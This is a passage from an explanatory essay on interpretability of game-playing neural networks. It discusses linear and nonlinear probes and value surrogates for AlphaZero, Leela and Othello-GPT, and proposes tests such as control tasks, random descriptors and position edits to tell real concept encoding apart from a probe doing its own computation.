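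The effect can be large. Suppose the positive activation is always 1, the queen is in danger in half of the positions, and all 64 squares are equally likely. The probe that minimises the formula above has an R² of 0.85 with λ = 0.003, 0.42 with λ = 0.006, and 0 with λ = 0.01, because every weight is then zero. If the activation were 10 instead of 1, the weights could be a tenth of the size and the penalty would barely lower the R². The R² of a sparse probe therefore depends on how large the relevant activations are and how many squares they cover, as well as on whether the encoding is linear.

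The sparse probes could predict each side's piece count from any layer, including the input, at any point in training. They could predict the difference between the two counts only after AlphaZero had trained, and better in later blocks than in earlier ones, even though a plain weighted sum of the input gives the difference exactly. The sparsity penalty probably explains this result. McGrath and colleagues conclude that it restricts the probe to a small part of the input.

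Rough arithmetic supports them. With the usual piece values, the weights in the exact formula for one side's material add up to 1,328. The queen, rook, bishop and knight together contribute 20 on each of 64 squares, and the pawn contributes 1 on each of the 48 squares where it can stand. At λ = 0.003 the penalty on these weights is about 4, which is small if one side's material has a variance of around 100. The penalty for the difference formula is about 8. If the difference typically varies by two points, its variance is 4, so always predicting the average gives a lower total of error and penalty than the exact formula. The improvement in later blocks suggests that AlphaZero has by then gathered the difference into a few activations.

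### Concepts that fade in later blocks

In well-trained checkpoints, R² for Stockfish's threats, material and imbalance scores instead peaks in an early block and then drops sharply. McGrath and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero may use the information for further calculations and then discard it, or may encode it in a more complex, nonlinear way. Either way, these concepts would be intermediate results that don't feed directly into the value or the choice of move.

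Depth alone doesn't make a concept fade. Each block adds its own result to the activations it received, then sets negative numbers to zero, so a readable concept stays readable unless later blocks cancel it or obscure it with other information. The information is also unlikely to be lost entirely, because late blocks probably still encode where the pieces are. A neural probe that restored the R² in block 18 would therefore be compatible with both readings, because it might be decoding a nonlinear code for threats or computing the threats from the positions of the pieces.

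There are at least two more possibilities. One is that the concept remains linear but spreads over more activations, which the L1 penalty discourages the probe from using. McGrath and colleagues suggest that this partly explains the fairly low R² for threats in general, since their probes predicted some specific threats accurately.

The other explanation is that AlphaZero's representation of the concept moves away from Stockfish's. The plain difference in piece counts becomes easier to read with depth, while Stockfish's material score, which also depends on where the pieces stand, becomes harder to read. If AlphaZero were discarding or scrambling material in general, both should become harder to read. The later blocks seem more likely to replace something close to Stockfish's valuation with AlphaZero's own. McGrath and colleagues also take the drop for Stockfish's material score as evidence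 that the two engines value material differently. A neural probe might raise R² here too, by learning to convert one valuation into the other.

In *Information based explanation methods for deep learning agents*, Hammersborg and Strümke repeated the probing on an open Leela network built like AlphaZero. They used the same kind of sparse probe on 12 checkpoints, with eight yes/no concepts and a set of random labels as a control. The results were very similar to AlphaZero's. The network first learned to represent whether it was in check, and soon afterwards threats to either queen.

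In general, this supports the AlphaZero probes well, but it doesn't support the drop, because the eight concepts don't include Stockfish's scores for threats, material or imbalance. The nearest parallel is that pawn concepts, such as doubled pawns, were easier to read in earlier blocks.

### Twelve queens in danger

A probe's errors can be more informative than its R². McGrath and colleagues took the probe for Stockfish's total score at block 10 of the final checkpoint and examined the largest 0.05% of its errors, about 15 of the 30,000 test positions. In 12 of them, the probe's prediction was better for White than Stockfish's score, and in all 12 White could take Black's queen, often without losing anything in return. This reflects the difference between the engines described earlier, since Stockfish handles such captures in its search.

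This is unlikely to be luck, even with only twelve positions. If White could take the queen in one position out of ten, the chance of finding it in all 12 would be one in a trillion. McGrath and colleagues also say that this was the first combination of concept, block and checkpoint they tried, and that they didn't adjust the cutoff. They expect this case to be exceptional, and think many other errors are simply failures of the probe.

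A richer probe might have hidden the pattern. Probes are trained to match Stockfish's score, even where that score leaves out something AlphaZero represents. AlphaZero's activations also encode whether the side to move can take a queen, which a probe can use to correct its estimate. A linear probe can only subtract a fixed amount whenever a queen is in danger, but the right amount is large if the queen is free and small if White loses a queen in return. A neural probe or boosted trees could learn this distinction from enough examples. R² would then rise and the 12 errors would shrink because the probe had learned to undo a difference between the engines, but the result would look like better evidence that AlphaZero encodes Stockfish's score nonlinearly.

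### Future moves in Leela

The best result from a nonlinear probe on Leela concerns moves rather than evaluations. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner and colleagues tested whether Leela's transformer represents the move it would play after the opponent's reply. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles and kept about 22,500 that Leela solves but a much weaker version of it doesn't, and in which the opponent's reply is fairly obvious.

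Their probe gives each square y the score

(U h_y) · (V h_t) + constant,

where h_y is the list of 768 activations on square y, t is the square the first move goes to, and the matrices U and V reduce each list to 32 numbers. The square with the highest score is the predicted destination of the later move. A second probe of the same form predicts where the piece comes from. After layer 12 of 15, the first probe found the right destination in 92% of the test puzzles. On a copy of Leela with random weights, it managed only 15%.

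The large gap makes it hard to believe that the probe computes most of the answer itself, though an untrained network could also score badly because it makes the pieces harder to locate. The form of the probe is a second reason to trust the result. Jenner and colleagues copied it from one of Leela's attention heads, which often moves information from the later move's destination square to the first move's destination square. The probe therefore does the same kind of calculation that Leela does in a single step. In more than 10% of the puzzles, setting that one connection to zero reduced the odds of the correct move by enough to turn a probability of 50% into 18% or less. Interventions measured on the value head's winning probability gave similar results, probably because the policy and value heads share most of the network.

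The probe is only partly nonlinear. It multiplies activations from two different squares, but once the first move is known, the score is a weighted sum of the activations on each candidate square. The result is therefore better evidence that Leela stores relations between squares than that it stores any single concept nonlinearly. It also comes from puzzles selected because they are hard and Leela solves them. In 83% of these, the opponent replies on the square the first move went to, usually by capturing a sacrificed piece, compared with 47% of puzzles before the selection.

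*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the probing to the player's next two moves, the fifth and seventh in the sequence. Accuracy fell with distance, and for the seventh move it was low but still better than on a random network. Accuracy also dropped sharply in Leela's last layer. Cruz suggests that the policy and value heads need information about the next move but little about later ones. If so, Leela uses the information and then discards it, as in the first reading of AlphaZero's drop. Probes also found information about the opponent's replies, although disturbing the squares of those replies had no significant direct effect on Leela's choice. Cruz could not determine whether Leela plans ahead or recognises sophisticated patterns.

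Information that a probe can decode doesn't always determine the output. Sandmann and colleagues collected 8,648 puzzles in which a middle layer of Leela ranks the correct move first, but late layers, most often the last one, override it in the final output. Probes of the same form still found the later move in up to 79% of these puzzles, compared with 90% of the solved ones. Leela's value head also rated the position after the correct move higher than the position after the other candidate in 97% of cases.

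A more recent study weakly suggests that a combination of concepts can affect a chess network more than the sum of its parts. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (Litman, 2026) examines Maia-3, which imitates human players of any chosen rating. As the rating rises from 700 to 2500, the attention heads that matter for a move lie deeper in the network. For knight forks of king and queen, their average depth increases by 0.86 layers. When Litman rearranges the board, the increase is 0.40 if the same move only gives check and 0.34 if it only attacks the queen, a total of 0.74. But for rook forks the increase is 0.52, less than the total of 0.63 for the two parts. Depth is also poor evidence of how the activations encode a fork.

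### Black and white, mine and theirs

Othello-GPT is the best warning against concluding too quickly that an encoding is nonlinear. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained this eight-layer transformer on the move lists of 20 million random games of Othello, in which two players place black and white discs and flip each other's. The network's input never included the board, but its top predicted move was legal 99.99% of the time. The researchers then trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty.

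Linear probes were wrong on at least 20.4% of squares in every layer. Neural probes with one hidden layer got the error down to 1.7%. On an untrained copy of Othello-GPT, the neural probes' error was at least 25.4%, so they evidently couldn't reconstruct the board from arbitrary activations. Li and colleagues also used the neural probes to change the activations so that they represented a different board, and the predicted moves changed to match. From this careful work, they reasonably concluded that Othello-GPT represents the board nonlinearly.

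Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, kept the network and changed the labels. Instead of black and white, they asked whether a disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. These are the accuracies in three of the layers, in percent:

| Probe | Labels | Layer 1 | Layer 4 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
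| Linear | Black, white, empty | 74.8 | 75.0 | 74.8 |
| Neural | Black, white, empty | 88.6 | 97.5 | 98.7 |
| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | 94.8 | 99.0 | 99.6 |

With the new labels, the linear probe was more accurate than the neural probe had been with the old ones. The new labels also suit the task better, because Othello-GPT predicts moves for both players in turn, and which moves are legal depends only on which discs belong to the player about to move.

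Let s be +1 on Black's turn and −1 on White's, and let m be +1 for the player's own disc, −1 for the opponent's and 0 for an empty square. The colour of the square, with black as +1, is then s × m. A linear probe can read s and m from the activations but can't multiply them. It can still identify empty squares, because whether a square is empty doesn't depend on whose turn it is. About 53% of the squares in Li and colleagues' data were empty, so a probe that identified all of them and guessed the colour of the rest would be right about 76% of the time, which is almost exactly the accuracy of the linear probes.

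The neural probe had therefore found information that was in Othello-GPT, but the probe did the multiplication itself. The comparison with an untrained network couldn't reveal this. The probe failed on the untrained network because m isn't readable there, so it had nothing useful to multiply. That failure made its success on the trained network look like a discovery about the encoding.

Nanda and colleagues also changed the board that the network represented by adding a single linear direction to its activations. The predicted moves then contained an average of 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 when the activations were unchanged. The more complicated method, which used neural probes, did no better, averaging 0.12 errors.

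The relabelling took little effort. Nanda's original write-up, *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, puts the core work at about 20 hours. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) later reported that linear probes with the new labels work even on a one-layer version of the network. In *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer*, Du, Hong and colleagues (2025) used such labels on a version they had trained themselves and found that accuracy rose from layer to layer.

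### The side to move in chess

Chess researchers could easily make the same mistake. AlphaZero's input always shows the board from the perspective of the side to move, and Leela's separates the player's pieces from the opponent's instead of white from black. But Stockfish's labels often give White's score minus Black's. As in the earlier king-safety example, such a label equals s × m, where m is the advantage of the side to move and s is +1 when White is to move and −1 when Black is. If the network records only m, a probe has to multiply it by s to recover the label.

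How badly a linear probe does then depends on the sample. If White is to move in a share f of the positions and m averages zero whoever is to move, the best R² from s and m is

R² = (2f − 1)².

The linear probe's R² is 0 when White is to move in half of the positions and 0.64 when White is to move in 90% of them. A neural probe could reach 1 in both samples, and its advantage over the linear probe would look like strong evidence for a nonlinear encoding.

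McGrath and colleagues describe mobility in one place as a comparison between the side to move and its opponent, but a footnote defines the total scores as White minus Black. Their results suggest that the labels and the activations shared a perspective. Otherwise a linear probe could hardly have reached an R² of 0.75 for the total score, unless AlphaZero converted its evaluation to White's point of view, which its value head does not require. A mismatch is also unlikely to explain the drop in later blocks, because probes could predict the same labels from earlier ones.

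Value surrogates also need labels that match the network's perspective. AlphaZero's value is from the perspective of the side to move, so a linear surrogate with White-minus-Black labels would explain almost nothing in a sample balanced between White and Black to move. Boosted trees that also received the side to move would do far better, and a researcher might report the improvement as a large interaction between concepts when it came only from the mismatch in perspective.

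Other choices of label usually lower a linear probe's R² less. For example, Stockfish squares its measure of king danger, and AlphaZero might encode the unsquared value. If that value were spread evenly between zero and some maximum, a linear probe for its square would still have an R² of 0.94. Labels that discard a sign lower R² more, such as the NNUE label that recorded whether only one side had a queen but not which side.

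Trying new labels also adds flexibility, since a researcher who tests enough of them may find one that a linear probe fits by luck. The change from colours to "mine" and "yours" is safer than most because it has no adjustable numbers, it follows from what Othello-GPT has to predict, and shifting activations along the resulting linear directions changes the network's moves as expected.

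## Which tests could separate the two explanations in chess?

Seven tests could help show whether a nonlinear surrogate has recovered how a chess network combines concepts or has learned to evaluate chess from the labels. Nobody appears to have run any of them in full on a value surrogate, though some studies have run parts of them or applied similar tests to concept probes. Both explanations can be partly true of the same surrogate, so the tests will more likely show how far each applies than rule one out.

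| Test | If the network combines the concepts | If the surrogate evaluates chess |
|---|---|---|
| Ladder of surrogates | A few curves and products bring most of the gain | R² keeps rising with capacity |
| Control task | The surrogate does badly on made-up values | It does well on them |
| Random descriptors | Concepts bring a much larger gain | Meaningless descriptors bring a similar gain |
| Other targets | The surrogate reproduces one network's peculiarities | It fits any strong network about equally well |
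| Learning curves | R² levels off early | R² keeps rising with more data |
| Transfer | The gain survives on unfamiliar positions | The gain shrinks if it relied on familiar piece placement |
| Small edits | Predicted changes match the network's, even its mistakes | They match sound chess instead |

### A ladder of surrogates

The first test is to fit increasingly flexible surrogates to the same labels and positions: a plain linear model, the same model with a tanh link, per-concept curves, pairwise products of concepts, boosted trees and a neural network. If two or three products account for most of the gain in R², a chess player can check whether each one makes sense. If R² rises only with the trees and the neural network, and keeps rising as they get larger, the surrogate is more likely to be computing its own evaluation of the positions.

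The network can also produce that second pattern if it combines concepts in ways that products capture poorly, such as through thresholds. Uneven tuning can also mislead, so each model should get the same tuning effort.

Stockfish's hand-written evaluation would make a good first test, because its formula is public. With the 13 Stockfish terms as labels, a linear surrogate already fits almost perfectly, so the richer models should find almost nothing more. With raw counts of pieces and attackers as labels, they should find the known interactions. A method that fails this test can't be trusted on AlphaZero.

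Near-copies of a position should all go into the same set, either training or test. Nagar and Tan (2026), in *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, trained language models on tic-tac-toe and, in one version of their data, kept all rotations and reflections of a board in the same set. This made little difference to their learning curves. Chess has fewer such symmetries, but swapping the colours and flipping the board produces an equivalent position.

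Each published study has used probes at only one level of flexibility. The studies also differ in their labels and target networks, so comparing their R² values wouldn't show what a more flexible probe contributes.

### A control task for chess

A chess version of Hewitt and Liang's control task needs types that recur across positions, as words do across sentences. A type could be a material signature, the full list of pieces each side has. Every position with a rook and four pawns against a bishop, a knight and four pawns would share one made-up value, drawn at random from the network's real values. The surrogate would train on these values and predict them for held-out positions.

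Even a perfect memoriser can't know the value of a signature that was missing from the training data. The best it can do there is to predict the average. If a share s of the held-out positions have familiar signatures, the highest R² it can expect is therefore about

R² = 1 − (1 − s) = s.

If 80% of held-out positions have familiar signatures, a score of 0.60 would be three quarters of the maximum. The test needs more than one draw of random values because a few signatures are very common. For example, all positions before the first capture share the same signature, so its value could have a large effect on the score.

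The surrogate's labels must also contain enough information to identify the types. A surrogate that receives only differences in piece counts can't distinguish a queen against a queen from a rook against a rook, so it would do badly on this control whatever its capacity. Building the types from the labels themselves is safer. Dividing each of the six Stockfish terms into three ranges gives 3⁶ = 729 types, and any surrogate that receives the six terms has the information to identify them.

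The first control tests only memorising, so a second could use a made-up rule. The researcher assigns a random number to every type of piece on every square, and more random numbers to certain pairs, such as a white knight on f3 with a black bishop on c5. The made-up value of a position is the sum of the numbers that apply. If the numbers for each type of piece average zero, counting pieces will help little in predicting this value. A surrogate that predicts it well from mobility, king safety and the other labels probably recovers the locations of many of the pieces from those labels.

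A high score on either control shows that a surrogate can memorise or reconstruct the board, but not that it did so when it learned the network's real values. A low score is more informative because it makes either process an unlikely source of the gain.

### Random board descriptors

A researcher can also keep the network's real values and replace the concepts with numbers that have no chess meaning. The closest precedent comes from Hex, a game in which two players fill cells to connect opposite edges of the board. *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (Lovering, Forde et al., 2022) used linear probes to look for nine human concepts in an AlphaZero-style Hex network. One is the bridge, a pair of pieces that the opponent can't separate because there are two ways to connect them.

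In a control experiment on a Hex network, researchers moved every cell of the board to a random new place, using the same mapping for every board. The scrambled boards contained the same information but no meaningful Hex patterns. The researchers then trained new probes to predict the original labels from the network's activations on these boards. They measured selectivity as the accuracy of the ordinary probes minus that of the new ones. Selectivity was high for concepts that could win the game immediately and slightly lower for those that would help only later.

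A linear probe on the raw board can reassign its weights to the new cells, so scrambling should make no difference to it. Selectivity at the input should therefore be about zero, and any selectivity in later layers comes from the network's processing of real Hex patterns. This makes scrambling a good control for concept probes. A value surrogate doesn't use activations, so the scrambling has to happen elsewhere.

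In chess, a researcher could shuffle the squares in the same way for every position, then apply the usual formulas for mobility, king safety and other concepts to the scrambled boards. This gives the same number of labels, with similar complexity. To match their distributions as well, the researcher replaces the lowest scrambled mobility score with the lowest real one, the second lowest with the second lowest real one, and so on. Scrambling doesn't change piece counts, so material needs separate treatment, such as a count with random piece values. Some formulas will also need changes to handle impossible boards, such as those with pawns on the first rank.

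If trees gain about as much from the scrambled labels as from the real ones, the gain has little to do with human concepts. A larger gain from the real labels is harder to interpret. Real concepts make it easier to evaluate a position, so a surrogate that had learned to evaluate chess would probably also do better with them. The test can therefore detect a surrogate that uses the labels mainly to identify positions, but not one that uses them to evaluate positions well.

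### Selectivity depends on the scale

The comparison also needs a rule for deciding which gain is larger. The following R² values are invented:

| Surrogate | Concepts | Random descriptors |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Pairwise products | 0.58 | 0.22 |
| Boosted trees | 0.72 | 0.45 |

One option is to compare the increases in R² over the linear surrogate. Another is to divide each increase by the linear surrogate's residual, which is 0.50 for the concepts and 0.80 for the descriptors:

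| Gain over the linear surrogate | Concepts | Random descriptors |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise products, increase in R² | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Pairwise products, share of the residual | 16% | 2.5% |
| Boosted trees, increase in R² | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Boosted trees, share of the residual | 44% | 31% |

The pairwise products gain more from the concepts, both in absolute terms and as a share of what was left to explain. The trees gain less in absolute terms but more as a share, so researchers could report from the same results that the trees passed or failed the control, depending on which measure they used.

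The scales give different results because the linear surrogates start from different R² values. The trees could add at most 0.50 with the concepts, but up to 0.80 with the descriptors. Shares account for this difference, but using shares assumes that all of the residual is predictable. Nobody knows the highest R² that any function of the concepts could reach on a real set of labels, but if it were 0.80, the trees would have captured 0.22 of an available 0.30, or 73%.

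Hewitt and Liang's original measure of selectivity, the real score minus the control score, is 0.30 for the linear surrogate, 0.36 for the pairwise products and 0.27 for the trees. By this measure the trees are the least selective of the three, even though they capture a larger share of the residual with the concepts than with the descriptors. A selectivity based on R² therefore means little unless the researcher states the scale, preferably before seeing the results.

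A researcher can avoid the disagreement by fitting the linear surrogate to the concepts and then training two sets of trees on its residual, one with the concepts as inputs and one with the random descriptors. Both sets start with the same 0.50 of the variance left to explain, so the set that gains more in R² also captures the larger share of that variance. Repeating this with many sets of random descriptors would show how often meaningless labels do as well as the concepts.

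### Other networks as targets

The same surrogates can also be fitted to different value outputs. An untrained network, the easiest target to get, would do little to separate the two explanations. Its values reflect neither learned combinations of concepts nor good chess, so both explanations predict that the gain seen on the trained network will mostly disappear. If the trees still gain a lot, they can fit almost any function of the board, which a control task would also reveal.

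Early checkpoints are more useful because a partly trained network makes systematic mistakes. When Kramnik compared AlphaZero's checkpoints for McGrath and colleagues, he found that the 32,000-step version overestimated its own attacks. A surrogate that recovers this checkpoint's use of king safety should also overestimate its attacks, while a sound chess evaluator would not. The size of the gain is less informative because it could grow with training under either explanation.

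McGrath and colleagues refitted only the surrogate with the tanh link at each checkpoint. Examining only internal activations might miss what changes during training. Nagar and Tan found that training their language models on tic-tac-toe neither added nor removed concept information, although the models became much better at choosing moves.

A second strong engine allows a sharper comparison. Write the values of two networks as g + d₁ and g + d₂, where g is the evaluation they share and d₁ and d₂ are their own deviations from it. Subtracting one from the other gives

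v₁ − v₂ = d₁ − d₂,

so the shared chess knowledge cancels out. If trees predict this difference on held-out positions better than a linear model does, they have found something nonlinear that is specific to at least one of the networks. If they don't, the networks may still combine concepts nonlinearly, but in the same way.

The two outputs need a common scale before the subtraction. If one network gives more extreme values than the other, the difference still depends on who is winning, and a chess evaluator could predict it. Fitting an increasing curve that predicts one network's values from the other's, and using the residuals instead of the raw difference, would remove most of this problem. Pálsson fitted linear surrogates to Stockfish's two evaluations separately, but did not model their difference.

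### Learning curves

A learning curve shows how R² on held-out positions changes with the number of training positions. A surrogate needs many more examples to learn the finer points of chess than to learn a simple combination of concepts. According to Hewitt and Liang, Zhang and Bowman (2018) showed that the amount of data helps distinguish trained language models from random ones.

The curve for pairwise products should level off almost immediately. By the usual approximation, estimating the 28 coefficients of a full quadratic in six labels from 1,000 positions adds only about 28/1,000, or 3%, to the residual variance. With 100,000 positions, the increase is negligible. If the trees' curve levels off slightly above the one for products, the trees have probably learned a threshold or a combination of three concepts. If it is still rising at a million positions, the trees are learning many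 small details.

Those details could still belong to the network, because dangerous attacks by three pieces are uncommon and a real interaction between them may take many examples to learn. In Hewitt and Liang's harder task, which involved grammatical links between words, reducing the training data greatly lowered accuracy on the real task as well, so slow learning isn't good evidence of memorising. Fast learning can also mislead, because general rules of chess can be easy to learn. Trees may need only a few hundred examples to learn that a threatened queen is bad for its owner. Nobody appears to have published learning curves for surrogates of a chess network. Plotting the concepts and the random descriptors together would make such curves easier to interpret.

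### Chess960 and unseen endgames

In a transfer test, the researcher trains the surrogates on ordinary positions and tests them on Chess960, where the pieces start on different squares. A nonlinear surrogate that uses small differences in mobility to recognise familiar piece arrangements should lose much of its advantage over the linear one. A surrogate that really combines concepts should keep more of that advantage, but so should one that uses general chess knowledge. A good result therefore doesn't rule out that the surrogate is itself a chess evaluator.

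The simulation by Kutluozen and colleagues is another reason for caution. They also tested linear probes outside the range of the training data, where probes on small random networks did worse than probes on trained ones. The difference nearly disappeared for large networks, so good transfer can come from a rich enough set of features.

A bad result on Chess960 positions is also ambiguous, because the network itself may behave differently on them, as did the transformer that Lomasov and colleagues probed for concepts. The spread of the network's values may also change, which alters R² even if the errors stay the same. Comparing the errors of the linear and nonlinear surrogates on the same Chess960 positions is a better test.

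Unseen endgames create further problems. Suppose the training positions have at least 13 pieces and the test positions have 12 or fewer. In the version of NNUE described earlier, the test positions go to sub-networks 0, 1 and 2, which produced none of the training values, so even a perfect account of the other five sub-networks could fail. Boosted trees also give the same output for everything beyond their last threshold. They might treat an endgame with five pieces like a position with 13, while a linear surrogate would at least extend its straight line.

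### Small edits to a position

The most direct test changes one feature of a position and compares the surrogate's predicted change with the network's. The network can evaluate any board, so it is even possible to measure an interaction without a surrogate. Take a position with White's king on g1, move the pawn in front of it from g2 to g4, and do the same after removing both queens. These values, from White's point of view, are invented:

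| | Pawn on g2 | Pawn on g4 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queens on the board | 0.10 | −0.35 | −0.45 |
| Queens removed | 0.08 | −0.02 | −0.10 |

Weakening the king's shelter lowers White's evaluation by 0.35 more with queens on the board than without them. The tanh link is almost linear in this range, so it can't explain the difference. A linear surrogate whose label records only the state of the pawn shelter predicts the same change in both rows. A nonlinear surrogate that has recovered the interaction between shelter and queens should predict a difference close to 0.35. It should do so in many positions, because the result in a single position could be due to a tactical accident.

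Strong networks usually respond to such edits as a good player would, so a general chess evaluator could also pass this test. Edits that the network misjudges are the most informative. If a long search shows that the pawn move is harmless but the network's value still falls sharply, a surrogate of that network should predict the fall. A surrogate that predicts no change matches sound chess evaluation better than it matches the network.

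Editing a position to change one concept usually changes others too. Moving the pawn to g4 also changes space and pawn structure, and some concepts can't be changed separately. McGrath and colleagues give the example of a queen that is pinned to its king. Removing the queen prevents its capture but also puts the king in check. AlphaZero is harder to test this way because it also receives the seven previous positions, which no longer fit the edited board. McGrath and colleagues found that this history improves play only slightly, so a version of the network without it would be easier to test.

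Removing a piece, as Spinnato did, is not a legal move and can change the position greatly. Pálsson tried it in Breakthrough, where players race to get a piece across the board. In one group of positions, the player to move won 90% of games, but 51% after Pálsson removed the piece that Shapley values ranked as most important. A change this large can hide the smaller effects of a combination of concepts.

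Making test positions from legal continuations avoids impossible boards. *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* uses such positions to test yes/no chess ideas that language models propose to explain why one move is better than another. Its "nearby negatives" are positions reached by following the better move for a while, then replacing a later move with a weaker one that loses the advantage. The idea "Black has a pawn on d6" may distinguish the original good and bad positions, but it fails this test if the pawn is still there after the advantage is lost.

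The same study fitted linear models to Stockfish's evaluation, using ten of these ideas at a time as labels. It then tested the models on pairs of positions, one reached through Stockfish's best move and the other through a weaker move from the same position. Models using sets of ideas that had done better on the earlier test ranked the pairs correctly more often. This is close to the test that value surrogates need, but it covers only linear models and measures only whether they identify the better position. Fitting boosted trees with the same labels could show whether a more flexible model also better predicts how much the evaluation changes.
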